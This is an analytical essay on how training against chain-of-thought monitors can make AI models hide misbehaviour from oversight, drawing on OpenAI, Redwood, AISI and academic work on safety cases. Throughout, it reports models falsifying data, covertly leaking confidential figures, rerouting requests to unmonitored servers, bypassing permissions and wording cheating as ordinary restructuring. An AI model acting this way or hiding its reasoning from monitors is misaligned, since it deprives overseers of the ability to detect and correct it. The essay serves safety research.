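The investigation is good evidence against large changes in what OpenAI measured. A grader that strongly punished honest reasoning would have shown up in the comparison of scores, and a general decline in how much the reasoning reveals would have shown up in the monitorability score. Both were real possibilities before the investigation.

Finding a rare change requires a search aimed at it. Researchers could start with the copy of GPT-5.4 Instant that was retrained without the grading. If that copy mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of attempts, a search through 3,000 of its transcripts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Researchers could then look for the same thing in the released model. This would take few resources compared with retraining, but it only works for disclosures that someone has thought of, and a reader might not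 recognise a less dramatic one.

OpenAI may already know the answer for Redwood's example. Its staff, or models that search transcripts for anomalies, may have read enough of the training data to notice talk of seeking power even if it appeared in only one in a thousand affected attempts. The staff told Redwood they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share the reason. How convincing the whole account is therefore depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds it very reasonable if the missing information supports OpenAI's conclusion, and somewhat weaker on the published evidence alone. Redwood thinks it would not be at all convincing to a reader who assumes that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade.

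Reading a released model's reasoning is a poor way to tell whether a grader saw that reasoning during training. In its post about Anthropic, written shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research congratulated OpenAI on apparently not having trained its models with graders that saw their chains of thought. It noted that OpenAI's models willingly described their intent to misbehave, and gave examples from o3. Those examples were real, but they could not show whether a grader had seen the reasoning of later models.

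Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the grading at OpenAI suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly concerning things. Even if it did, Redwood expects that a monitor would probably catch the affected model attempting something damaging, because the model would still tend to reveal the attempt in its reasoning. Redwood thinks that training on the chain of thought mostly makes a model less likely to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write down, and does less to help it think without writing. The main harm would be that developers would know less about what the model is like. They might miss evidence that it had bad goals, and it might act on those goals in small ways that require no written plan.

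### No intent required

The model in the example need not be hiding anything on purpose. The goal may remain, since the grader penalized the sentence and not whatever led the model to write it. This would be an unusually pure case of selected evasion, because the developers didn't know that a monitor was part of the reward, and the model needn't have known either.

Deliberate evasion is still possible. Anthropic saw more reasoning about graders during the training of Opus 4.8 than in earlier models. But neither company's evidence suggests that a model guessed a grader could read its reasoning, and Redwood's scenario could happen without such a guess.

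A suppressed habit can also pass to later models that train on the outputs of the one that acquired it. Redwood Research raises this worry about OpenAI, and Anthropic describes such a lineage in a footnote about Mythos Preview. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned in the same way from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also selected some of the transcripts using filters that could read the chain of thought, and fixing the reward code would not undo the effects of either the inheritance or the filtering.

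For that reason, Redwood advises against focusing too much on accidental grading. It thinks that inherited habits, and the way rewards for outputs can spill over into the reasoning, could well matter more than the small amount of grading at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, makes a similar guess about Anthropic. Greenblatt thinks that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training that in effect optimises against the chain of thought. But Greenblatt doubts that accidental grading is the main source of that pressure. A more likely source, in Greenblatt's view, is that Claude models don't separate their thinking sharply from their answers and sometimes think in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to look at.

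## Why internal inspection can fail before any model lies deliberately

Training with a grader can teach a model to drop a revealing remark even if the model has no idea that anyone reads it. This possibility is missing from a common and fairly reassuring picture of how safeguards would fail, in which models first tell lies that people easily catch, more capable models later learn to defeat internal inspection, and only the most capable pretend to accept correction while they wait for a chance to resist it. If failures came in this order, developers could treat each one as a warning of the next. A developer who had never caught a model lying could trust its activation probes, and a developer whose probes still worked could trust its shutdown tests.

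If all these failures are deliberate, the order makes sense, because each stage needs most of the abilities of the one before, plus some new ones. A model can lie with a single false sentence. To hide a plan from a monitor, it must also know and control what the monitor reads. To fake acceptance of correction, it needs a goal that outlasts training updates, and it must behave well in every test while hiding that goal from inspectors.

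### A window for catching deceit

A commenter on Sharkey's article about circumventing interpretability argues that an AI must become deceitful before it can decide to make itself harder to interpret, because trying to do so is itself deceitful. Researchers who inspect a model throughout training would therefore have a period in which the model is already deceitful but has not yet made itself harder to interpret.

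The comment refers to a method its author had already proposed in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (Dearnaley, 2023). Language models learn about deceit from human text, long before any reinforcement learning. They can also be bad at lying. When Dearnaley asked ChatGPT to lie about the location of the Eiffel Tower, it put the tower in Antarctica. If later training makes a model deceitful, Dearnaley expects it to reuse what it learned from human text, since reinventing such complicated behaviour would take much longer.

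Researchers could look for the parts of the network that are active in deceitful text but not in honest text, before the model has any reason to disguise them. They would then check the same parts in copies of the model saved later in training. Honesty training should make these parts less active. If they become more active, the developer should abandon the run, rethink the rewards and start again. To avoid detection, the model would have to rebuild the parts it uses for deceit elsewhere in the network and return the original parts to their expected state. It would have to do both between two saved copies, without knowing when the developer would save them.

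This is a good argument about deliberate evasion if researchers can find the right parts of the network, but it doesn't cover evasion that training produces without deceit. Dearnaley imagines raters who slightly prefer flattery and a model that associates flattery with deceit, so that rewarding flattery also strengthens deceit. But training could instead reinforce only the flattering sentences, which would make the answers more misleading without activating the parts of the network that researchers were monitoring.

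Dearnaley also advises developers not to modify a model based on what the inspection finds, because this could train it to deceive in ways that are harder to recognize. This could happen even if the model had never been deceitful.

### The argument against the expected order

The case for thinking that inspection could fail first has four premises:

1. A model can defeat a safeguard deliberately only if it has certain abilities. It must know or guess what the safeguard checks, plan around it and control the signal, and it needs a reason to do so.
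2. Training can defeat a safeguard by selection. Whether and when this happens depends on how much pressure the training applies, how common the missed behaviour is at the start, and how large the safeguard's blind spot is.
3. Selection can work on a model that lacks the abilities in the first premise.
4. The safeguard fails as soon as either of these things happens.

Inspection can therefore fail in a model that has never tried to deceive anyone and would be bad at it. Deception here means lying for the model's own reasons. It excludes writing false statements on request, which models have been able to do for years, as the Antarctic Eiffel Tower example shows.

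A short calculation with the toy model of selection makes the second premise more precise. Suppose there are two kinds of cheating that earn the same reward from the task. The monitor catches most cheating of the first kind, which starts with a share v of all attempts, and misses most of the second kind, which starts with a share m. Each flag costs P points. Let b be the difference between the shares of each kind that the monitor flags, so that a larger b means a larger blind spot. The ratio of missed to caught cheating then grows in proportion to exp(P · b · t), and the missed kind becomes the more common one at

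t = ln(v/m) / (P · b)

With the earlier figures (v = 39.9%, m = 0.1%, P = 1 and b = 0.9), this takes about 6.7 units of training. If the missed kind starts out ten times as common, it takes about 4.1 units. Halving the penalty doubles the time, and without a penalty it never happens.

This formula has no term for what the model knows about the monitor. Capability can still matter indirectly, because a more capable model can carry out more kinds of misbehaviour without writing down a plan, which raises m. The third premise is only that selection doesn't depend on the particular abilities that deliberate evasion requires.

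Deliberate evasion cannot happen until models acquire the abilities it requires. Evasion selected by training depends on what a developer does in one training run, and a developer could cause it in a weak model at any time. Either could therefore come first. The expected order may still hold if developers apply little pressure during training and their monitors have small blind spots, but developers would need to check whether their own training meets those conditions.

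### Misleading people and accepting correction without intent

The other two stages of the expected order can also fail without intent. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards an answer based on a prediction of how people would rate it. Cundy points out that this can reward deception when tricking users is easier than solving their problems.

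*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs and earned reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly judge programs with a few simple tests. The researchers then paid people to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

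Training made the outputs more convincing but hardly more correct. Afterwards, evaluators accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers in one version of the question task, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, so they weren't making less effort. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

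Wen and colleagues also tested a probe on their model, and it did little better than guessing. The probe was based on a method that had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model with a backdoor, a hidden fault planted by researchers. One possible reason for the difference is that the backdoored model had a distinct internal state when it wrote bad code, whereas Wen and colleagues' model may not have represented its programs as wrong.

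The size of these effects is doubtful. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check the answer. When the critics supplied the full passages, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They retested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

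*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They write that many companies cut off long inputs in training. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters without time to check long documents. This fairly describes some real supervision, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should lack the passage too.

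The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but better evidence that training can do so when a model has little chance of being right. Models of this size probably did not plan to fool anyone. ICLR Blogposts accepts the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and adds that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

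Clumsy lies were expected to provide the earliest warning because people would catch them, but training on people's approval discourages the false statements that people catch. The developer may see fewer lies with each round of training and conclude that the model is becoming more honest.

There is less evidence about acceptance of correction, which Wen and colleagues did not study, but a similar failure is easy to imagine. Suppose a developer trains an agent on shutdown drills, rewarding it for stopping when it receives a message that a person wants it to stop. In other tasks, the developer rewards it for getting past expired passwords and broken tools. Later, a person tries to stop the agent by revoking its access, and it looks for another way in. The agent had learned to stop when it reads a certain kind of message and to treat lost access as an obstacle, without ever pretending to accept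 correction.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some similar behaviour. In simulated coding work, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a workspace for testing. When the normal route didn't allow this, Astra opened an administrative connection and changed the database directly without asking. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra often asked the user for permission before taking certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, Astra recognized in its reasoning that the messages were automated, so misunderstanding can't explain all of them. Neither result shows how Astra acquired these habits.

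### What the dates show

If the argument is right, evasion selected by training can appear while models still have little deliberate control over their reasoning. The published results are consistent with this.

| Date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | An OpenAI coding agent, less advanced than the company's best model | After training with a penalty, the monitor missed nearly all of its cheating |
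| March 2026 | Current frontier models | They followed instructions about their reasoning in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | It followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long |

Baker and colleagues reported that a monitor had failed a year before OpenAI found that newer models could still barely control their reasoning. The large rise in control came six months later. A developer who waited for signs of deliberate control before worrying about the monitor would have been about 18 months late.

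Nobody gave the 2025 coding agent the later test, so its level of control is unknown. The results also don't rule out that it represented the monitor and left out its plans for that reason, though the low scores of later models make this less likely.

Low scores can understate what a model can do. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, begin their reasoning with "Okay" more than 99% of the time. Instructions such as "write in capitals" made a suitable first word more likely, but "Okay" still had a probability above 98%. When the researchers blocked "Okay" and "Alright" as first words, average compliance rose from 8% to 25% in Qwen and from 3% to 23% in OLMo. Adding examples to the prompt raised it further, to 49% and 37%.

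Some of the difficulty is therefore in starting, and the models can often carry on once they have begun correctly. A model can't block its own first word, so the result doesn't mean that these models could have used this control to hide. But Van Deventer and colleagues mention earlier work in which a little extra training raised controllability, which suggests the obstacle may be easy to remove.

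Hiding a plan mainly requires leaving something out, but blocking the usual openings mostly helped models follow instructions to add text or change its style. Across 12 models, those that were better at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at omitting, with an average correlation of −0.29. They were also mostly easier to monitor, while models that were better at omitting were sometimes harder to monitor. An average over all types of instruction is therefore a weak measure of how well a model can evade a monitor.

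This is less of a problem for Astra's score, because OpenAI reports that control rose on all eight types of instruction. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked it to identify a historical official. It filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. This is an easy case because the question takes no written reasoning, but Astra's response looks more like hiding than a change of style does.

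Selection and deliberate control may not be independent either. In a comment on Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, one co-author suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have scored unusually high because its developer had put training pressure on its reasoning. Later Claude models scored lower, perhaps because they had no such pressure and more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If this guess is right, training pressure on a model's reasoning can produce selected evasion and also make deliberate evasion easier. Both might then appear at about the same time, giving a developer even less warning.

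The dates also depend on when researchers chose to look. Baker and colleagues deliberately built a setting with easy loopholes and included a monitor in the reward. A similar result might have come earlier if someone had tried, or much later if nobody had. A cleaner test would take several models from one family, measure how well each can omit things from its reasoning, and then train them all against the same monitor. If evasion appeared even in the models with almost no such ability, that would strongly support the argument.

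### Fewer visible lies and weaker inspection

The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is a better comparison in one respect, because the same developer ran many of the same tests on both. Chain-of-thought monitorability declined from Sol to Astra, while visible lying fell sharply in at least one test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research gave the models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, in which Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If lying were a warning of trouble with inspection, visible lying should have increased before or during the decline in monitorability.

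Astra may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. It wrote that it suspected one in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, and Apollo does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. But this doesn't support the expected order, because a developer looking for lies would have seen fewer whatever the reason.

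The order doesn't fit the results from SHADE-Arena either, where both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata. Astra therefore hid information in its output less well than Sol, although its reasoning generally revealed less.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter or missing reasoning. Wording also contributed. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate. It is also fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, so the decline probably isn't an example of the selection that Baker and colleagues studied. Some of it may be an incidental loss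 of visibility. The comparison therefore supports the broader claim that inspection can weaken before a model tells any lies, but not the specific claim that selection against a monitor comes first.

### Faults that a model is unaware of

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI, May 2026) identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight of AI systems could degrade. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profit organizations. Its central finding is that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

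Oversight depends on properties such as reasoning in readable text, a limited ability to game tests, and internal representations that people can interpret. New designs can threaten these properties. A model might store its memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or keep updating its weights between sessions. Developers could adopt several of these changes because they make models cheaper or more useful, even if no model is trying to escape oversight.

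The researchers estimated the severity and likelihood of the most serious pathways. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. These estimates are judgments, and the experts disagreed about some basic matters, such as whether models will eventually do most of their reasoning in hidden internal states and whether monitoring actions alone would be enough to prevent harm.

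In a personal introduction to the report, Taylor describes current oversight as fairly good. Developers can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, either by reading their reasoning or because the models admit it. When researchers build a model with a hidden goal that it is aware of, other researchers can usually find the goal. But according to a footnote, faults are usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of them, such as a backdoor unconnected to the rest of the model's behaviour, or bad behaviour that occurs only under certain conditions.

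A plausible reason is that many detection methods depend on a model's ability to recognize its own habits. A model can't report a habit it doesn't recognize, and it has no reason to mention that habit in its reasoning. If Taylor is right, developers will tend to find deliberate faults first even when other faults are already present, so the order in which they discover failures would be a poor guide to the order in which the failures occur.

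The comparison with selected evasion is imperfect because Taylor's examples include faults that researchers planted on purpose. A model that evades a monitor through habit may also be aware that it is cheating, but not of why its reasoning no longer mentions it. A probe for cheating could still work on such a model, as it did on the open models whose reasoning had stopped mentioning their cheating.

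### Can developers simply avoid the pressure?

Since selected evasion needs training pressure, developers can in principle avoid it by keeping monitors out of the reward. In the formula above, no evasion develops if the penalty is zero. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) recommends against strong pressure on the reasoning of frontier models and advises extreme caution even with light pressure.

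Keeping to this rule is harder, and Baker and colleagues list several incentives to break it. A company that shows reasoning to its users will want it to comply with its content policies, and shorter reasoning costs less. Training against a monitor can also produce a more capable and apparently better-behaved model, at least at first. Some of these incentives have workarounds, such as having a separate model write a presentable summary for users. But pressure on the reasoning can also arise by accident, as it did with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had restated its commitment not to put direct pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models two months before it disclosed the faulty grader.

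Using inspection only to accept or reject a finished training run applies much less pressure, but it still selects for bad models that the inspection misses. Suppose inspection rejects 90% of bad models and accepts all good ones. If 20% of runs produce a bad model, only about 2% of the accepted models are bad. If a flawed setup produces a bad model in 95% of runs and the developer keeps restarting without fixing it, about 66% of the accepted models are bad. Dearnaley's advice to rethink the rewards before starting again is therefore essential to that proposal.

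### Simple misbehaviour and limited harm

So far, the clearest cases of selected evasion involve simple misbehaviour, such as making a test pass trivially. A long, harmful plan should be harder to hide because the model has to work it out in writing. OpenAI's findings on Astra give this some support. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

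However, some simple actions are harmful. In an OpenAI evaluation, researchers told Astra to carry out secret sabotage while it did an ordinary coding task. In one run, it rerouted a request to a server without monitoring and presented the change as a permitted test. A specialized monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions did not flag it. The researchers had given Astra step-by-step instructions, and such instructions made it easier for Astra to evade monitors that read only its reasoning. Training that gave a model a lot of practice at an action could have a similar effect, because the model would have less to work out in writing, but this is speculation. Encouragingly, the same evaluation found that Astra's evasion rate was close to zero when a sensitive monitor could see everything it did.

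Another objection is that a model without a strategy can do only limited harm. It won't coordinate with other copies of itself, wait for a good opportunity or change its approach when developers block it. Once noticed, a fixed habit should also be easier to correct than a plan. So selected evasion is less dangerous than deliberate evasion in any single case.

Every copy of a model has the same habits. In the simulation of internal coding tasks, 34 of Astra's 54,218 attempts received serious misalignment flags. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 630. A monitor caught those cases, but an equally rare habit that it couldn't detect could do similar damage for much longer. A blind spot may also outlast the harmless model in which it first appeared. If a later model inherits it and deliberately tries to evade the monitor, the blind spot will already hide some of what that model does.

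### Whether anyone notices the obfuscation

Finally, obfuscation can itself be a warning. If developers notice that a monitor has stopped working, they can respond before any model takes advantage of the failure, and losing lies as an early signal matters less. Something like this happened with Astra when OpenAI measured the decline and published it.

Failures of inspection are hard to notice because flags drop whether a model has stopped cheating or has only stopped writing about it. In 2025, OpenAI expected that it would be hard to tell when a model begins to hide its intent. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* makes a similar point about the whole field. It describes current techniques as largely working well, but warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

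Developers who notice that they can see less of a model's thinking can't tell from this what the model is doing, and the loss may continue. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because other tests indicated that it was better aligned than Sol.

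Some of that evidence depends on the same reasoning text. To check whether Astra had behaved better only because it suspected a test, OpenAI excluded the simulated coding tasks in which either model's reasoning suggested that it suspected one. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the remaining tasks. But a model that writes down less of its reasoning may also leave out its suspicions, so this check is weaker for Astra than it would have been for an earlier model.

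## What the distinction changes in safety arguments and training practice

Developers increasingly justify releasing a powerful model with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The easiest kind to make is an inability argument, which holds that the model can't do the harm, so developers don't have to show that it wouldn't. Training can make monitors ineffective even if the model can't deliberately evade them. Developers who rely only on the model's inability to evade monitors may therefore trust the monitors' reports when they shouldn't.

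### What an inability argument leaves out

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out the argument for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. It splits the risk into three factors:

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(catastrophe | will scheme)

Developers who make an inability argument try to show that the first factor is small. They test whether the model can reason strategically about its situation and act covertly. If the model fails these tests convincingly, the product is small whatever the other factors are. But the formula covers only scheming, so it leaves out the risk from a model that evades a monitor through habits learned in training.

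Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (an understanding of its deployment and oversight) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the first claim by citing two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth, because ordinary checks let a single bad change through. A monitor with a blind spot could also let a bad change through.

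When the argument is about a monitor, it runs roughly like this:

1. The monitor caught 95% of misbehaviour in tests.
2. The model can't deliberately evade the monitor.
3. So the monitor will catch about 95% of the model's misbehaviour in use.

The conclusion also needs the premise that training has not favoured misbehaviour that the monitor misses. The tests would already support this premise if they used the finished model and covered everything that training might have rewarded. Tests that use an earlier version of the model, or cover only misbehaviour that researchers thought to provoke, support it much less.

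Inability arguments may not last much longer anyway. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the Gemini argument for a coding agent and expects any future version to drop the part about inability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that a model that lacks an ability during testing can gain it later through tools or further training. The missing premise would then matter more, because developers would rely more on monitors to stop a model capable of harm.

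### Evidence for the missing premise

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) comes close to stating this premise. It proposes a safety case with two parts: that the model can't carry out a catastrophic task without its chain of thought, and that a monitor would catch the dangerous reasoning if the model wrote it down.

To test the second part, researchers can give the model increasing help with evasion: a description of the monitor, strategies for hiding, private space to plan, an automated search for better strategies, and finally reinforcement learning against the monitor. Scott Emmons and colleagues found that enough of this training led to complete evasion. Schulz therefore asks how much pressure evasion takes and whether the model's ordinary training applied a comparable amount. Schulz calls a rigorous comparison of the two an open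 problem.

In the meantime, a developer can collect less direct evidence. It can list everything that contributed to the reward and record what each grader could see, though this would not reveal habits inherited from earlier models. It can measure the monitor's recall at several stages of training, using misbehaviour identified without the monitor. It can also retrain a copy without the suspected pressure, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Instant. All of these checks could miss rare changes, so the developer should state in its safety case how small a change its evidence could detect.

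Recall figures also need careful reading. The adjusted score that Guan and colleagues introduced for misbehaviour caused by a hint gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show that the recall it uses is an upper limit, and derive a lower one. If the hint accounts for at least a share R of the hinted answers, and the monitor flags a share s of them, then its recall on the answers the hint caused lies between

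(s + R − 1) / R and s / R

with both limits kept between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, where R was 71%, a monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers has a recall somewhere between 44% and 85%. A cautious safety case would use the lower figure.

### Checking a model and rewarding it

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 200 are bad. A monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, and the developer discards every model it flags.

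| | Bad models that pass | Good models that pass | Share of passing models that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor only checks finished models | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Training has driven the monitor's recall to zero | 200 | 760 | 21% |

In the second case, checking is slightly worse than choosing a model at random, because the monitor still discards some good models.

The second row is calculated as if training against the monitor never improved a model. This is too pessimistic, because such training sometimes reduces misbehaviour. But to do as well as checking alone, it would have to cut the share of bad candidates from 20% to about 2.4%, and the developer would need some other way to confirm that reduction.

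MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, makes the argument from a less favourable starting point, in which nine in ten training ideas produce a misaligned model and the test is right 90% of the time but easy to get around. Discarding models until one passes the test gives an even chance that it is aligned. Penalizing failure during training probably leaves the chance at about 10%, because it turns models that would have failed the test into misaligned models that pass it. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence works fairly well, but a poster offering a million pounds for a translation will attract people who look it up.

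A commenter objects that the candidates may not be independent, since the same flaw could affect every training idea on the list. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that all the candidates are bad and an 80% chance that all are good. If the developer tests one model and gives up when it fails, a model that passes is still bad only 2.6% of the time. If the developer keeps trying until something passes, the final model is bad 20% of the time, the same as with no monitor. A single rejection should already worry the developer, because it raises the chance that every candidate is bad from 20% to 82%.

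### How repeated checks turn into pressure

After a model fails, developers usually read the flagged transcripts, change the data or the reward, and build on whatever passed, rather than starting from scratch. Some of these changes remove the fault, and others only hide it from the monitor. Both kinds pass the next check, so developers keep both. Schulz counts this selection as a source of pressure towards evasion even when the monitor's verdict is never used in the reward.

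The effect can build up slowly. Suppose the monitor always misses the same kinds of fault, and each new model inherits all the faults of the last one that passed. If each generation has a 2.6% chance of adding a fault that the monitor misses, the chance that the current model is bad after ten generations is

1 − 0.974¹⁰ ≈ 23%

This is about as bad as having a monitor with zero recall from the start, although every model passed its check.

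Checking a model with a monitor and revising it in response still creates much weaker pressure than training directly on the monitor's verdict. A hundred checks give a hundred verdicts, while a single coding run by Wong and colleagues scored over 100,000 outputs. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to such checks, but says this is far less of a problem in practice than overfitting in training. The risk grows when developers use detailed results to decide what to change, because these reveal much more about the monitor than a pass or fail. Developers could therefore keep one monitor for final decisions, count how often they consult it, and replace it from time to time.

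### Whether to train against monitors

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest position. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, he says developers may train on what a model produces, but never on how the model arrived at it or on what an inspection of that process finds. Developers use inspection to discover misbehaviour, and training on its results teaches the model to defeat it. Mowshowitz thinks the rule is worth its drawbacks even for selfish reasons, because customers would pay several times as much for a modest gain in reliability on important tasks.

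OpenAI's advice is less absolute. The company warns mainly against strong pressure and hopes that research will find safer methods. One reason it gives is that ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model that its chain of thought is a private space where nobody punishes it for what it thinks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends in an issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability that, all else equal, developers should prefer not to train reasoning to look nice. But it says that rewarding good reasoning steps might be worthwhile even if monitorability suffers.

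*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for using some monitors in training. Alignment training already rewards stand-ins for good behaviour, such as a judge's approval, so developers have to choose which stand-ins to train on and which to keep for evaluation. The post's conditions for doing this include strong and varied monitors, limits on how far training can move the model, and separate monitors for evaluation.

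In one encouraging experiment, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden weaknesses into code. When a monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler weaknesses. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to persuade the monitor that the code was harmless. Against both monitors at once, the model couldn't use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the monitor that read it. This suggests that different monitors can be hard to fool together, although a more capable model, or one trained for longer, might still do it.

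Researchers at FAR.AI got more mixed results when they trained coding models against deception probes, in a setting where the models naturally learned to write the expected test answers into their code. Training changed some models' activations so that the probes no longer responded, while other models wrote justifications for the cheating. The models became honest when the penalty for detection was large enough and the limits on how much training could change them were tight enough.

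The post also quotes Josh Levy, who suggests that the agent in OpenAI's 2025 experiment might have found honest work easier to learn if the monitor had seen its actions as well as its reasoning.

Bronson Schoen, quoted in the same post, objects that if developers train against a model's internal states and the bad behaviour disappears, they need another detector to check whether it has really gone. He expects companies to skip this check and assume that a useful technique is safe until someone proves otherwise. Nanda replies that there are many ways to inspect a model's internals, and that breaking one kind of probe may leave others intact.

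Suppose, extending the earlier example, that training against one monitor halves the share of bad candidates to 10%, and a separate monitor then checks the finished models, again wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. If the separate monitor still catches 90% of the bad models, only 1.2% of the models that pass are bad, which is better than checking without the training. If it catches only 60%, then 4.5% of those that pass are bad, which is worse. The training helps only if the separate monitor's recall stays above about 78%.

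Wong and colleagues found that judges that took no part in training also lost much of their accuracy, so developers can't assume that a monitor will stay accurate just because it was kept out of training. Developers could measure this loss by training a model against one detector and recording how much worse other detectors become at finding the misbehaviour that remains.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Both expect a monitor to be much less informative once a model has trained against it, and the more permissive side doesn't recommend simply penalizing the model whenever the monitor flags it. It prefers, for example, to have a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, derive a principle from the description, and teach the model to reason about that principle. It is also keener to train away reward hacking than scheming, and says that developers who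 catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

Given the evidence so far, a ban on penalizing suspicious reasoning during training looks like a sensible default for frontier models, because chain-of-thought monitoring would be hard to replace. The case for a ban is weaker when developers keep several monitors with different blind spots out of training, or when the reward for the reasoning doesn't conflict with the reward for the task.

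### What each measure protects against

| Measure | Selected evasion | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model can evade a monitor | No | Yes, if the model does its best on the test |
| Keeping monitors out of the reward | Yes, but indirect pressure remains | No |
| Checking with monitors held out of training | Yes, if their blind spots differ | Yes, if the model can't anticipate them |
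| Scanning for leaked reasoning | Only when a grader sees the reasoning | No |
| Disclosing monitorability indicators | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
| Rewarding informative reasoning | Yes, in small experiments | Uncertain |

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher quoted by thezvi, worries that people see keeping monitors out of the reward as a cure-all, even though a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to reveal its deception in its reasoning. A monitor held out of training can help against both kinds of evasion, but it becomes less useful each time developers act on its results.

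OpenAI scanned past training runs and found that it had accidentally graded GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning. A scan would be more useful before training starts. Developers could plant a random string in the reasoning of some test attempts and search every grader's input for it. If this covered every task, it would find rare errors that a sample of 100 episodes usually misses. It would not detect training pressure on the reasoning that comes from rewarding the output.

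Public disclosure would let outsiders follow a decline in monitorability and compare companies. The November 2026 version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* chooses five indicators from 21 candidates:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and examine relevant details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning
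- how well the reasoning reflects what the model actually computed
- what share of harmful behaviour escapes the monitoring system
- how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning

An audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that all three fully reported the last indicator and partly reported the other four. But they use different tests, so their figures are hard to compare.

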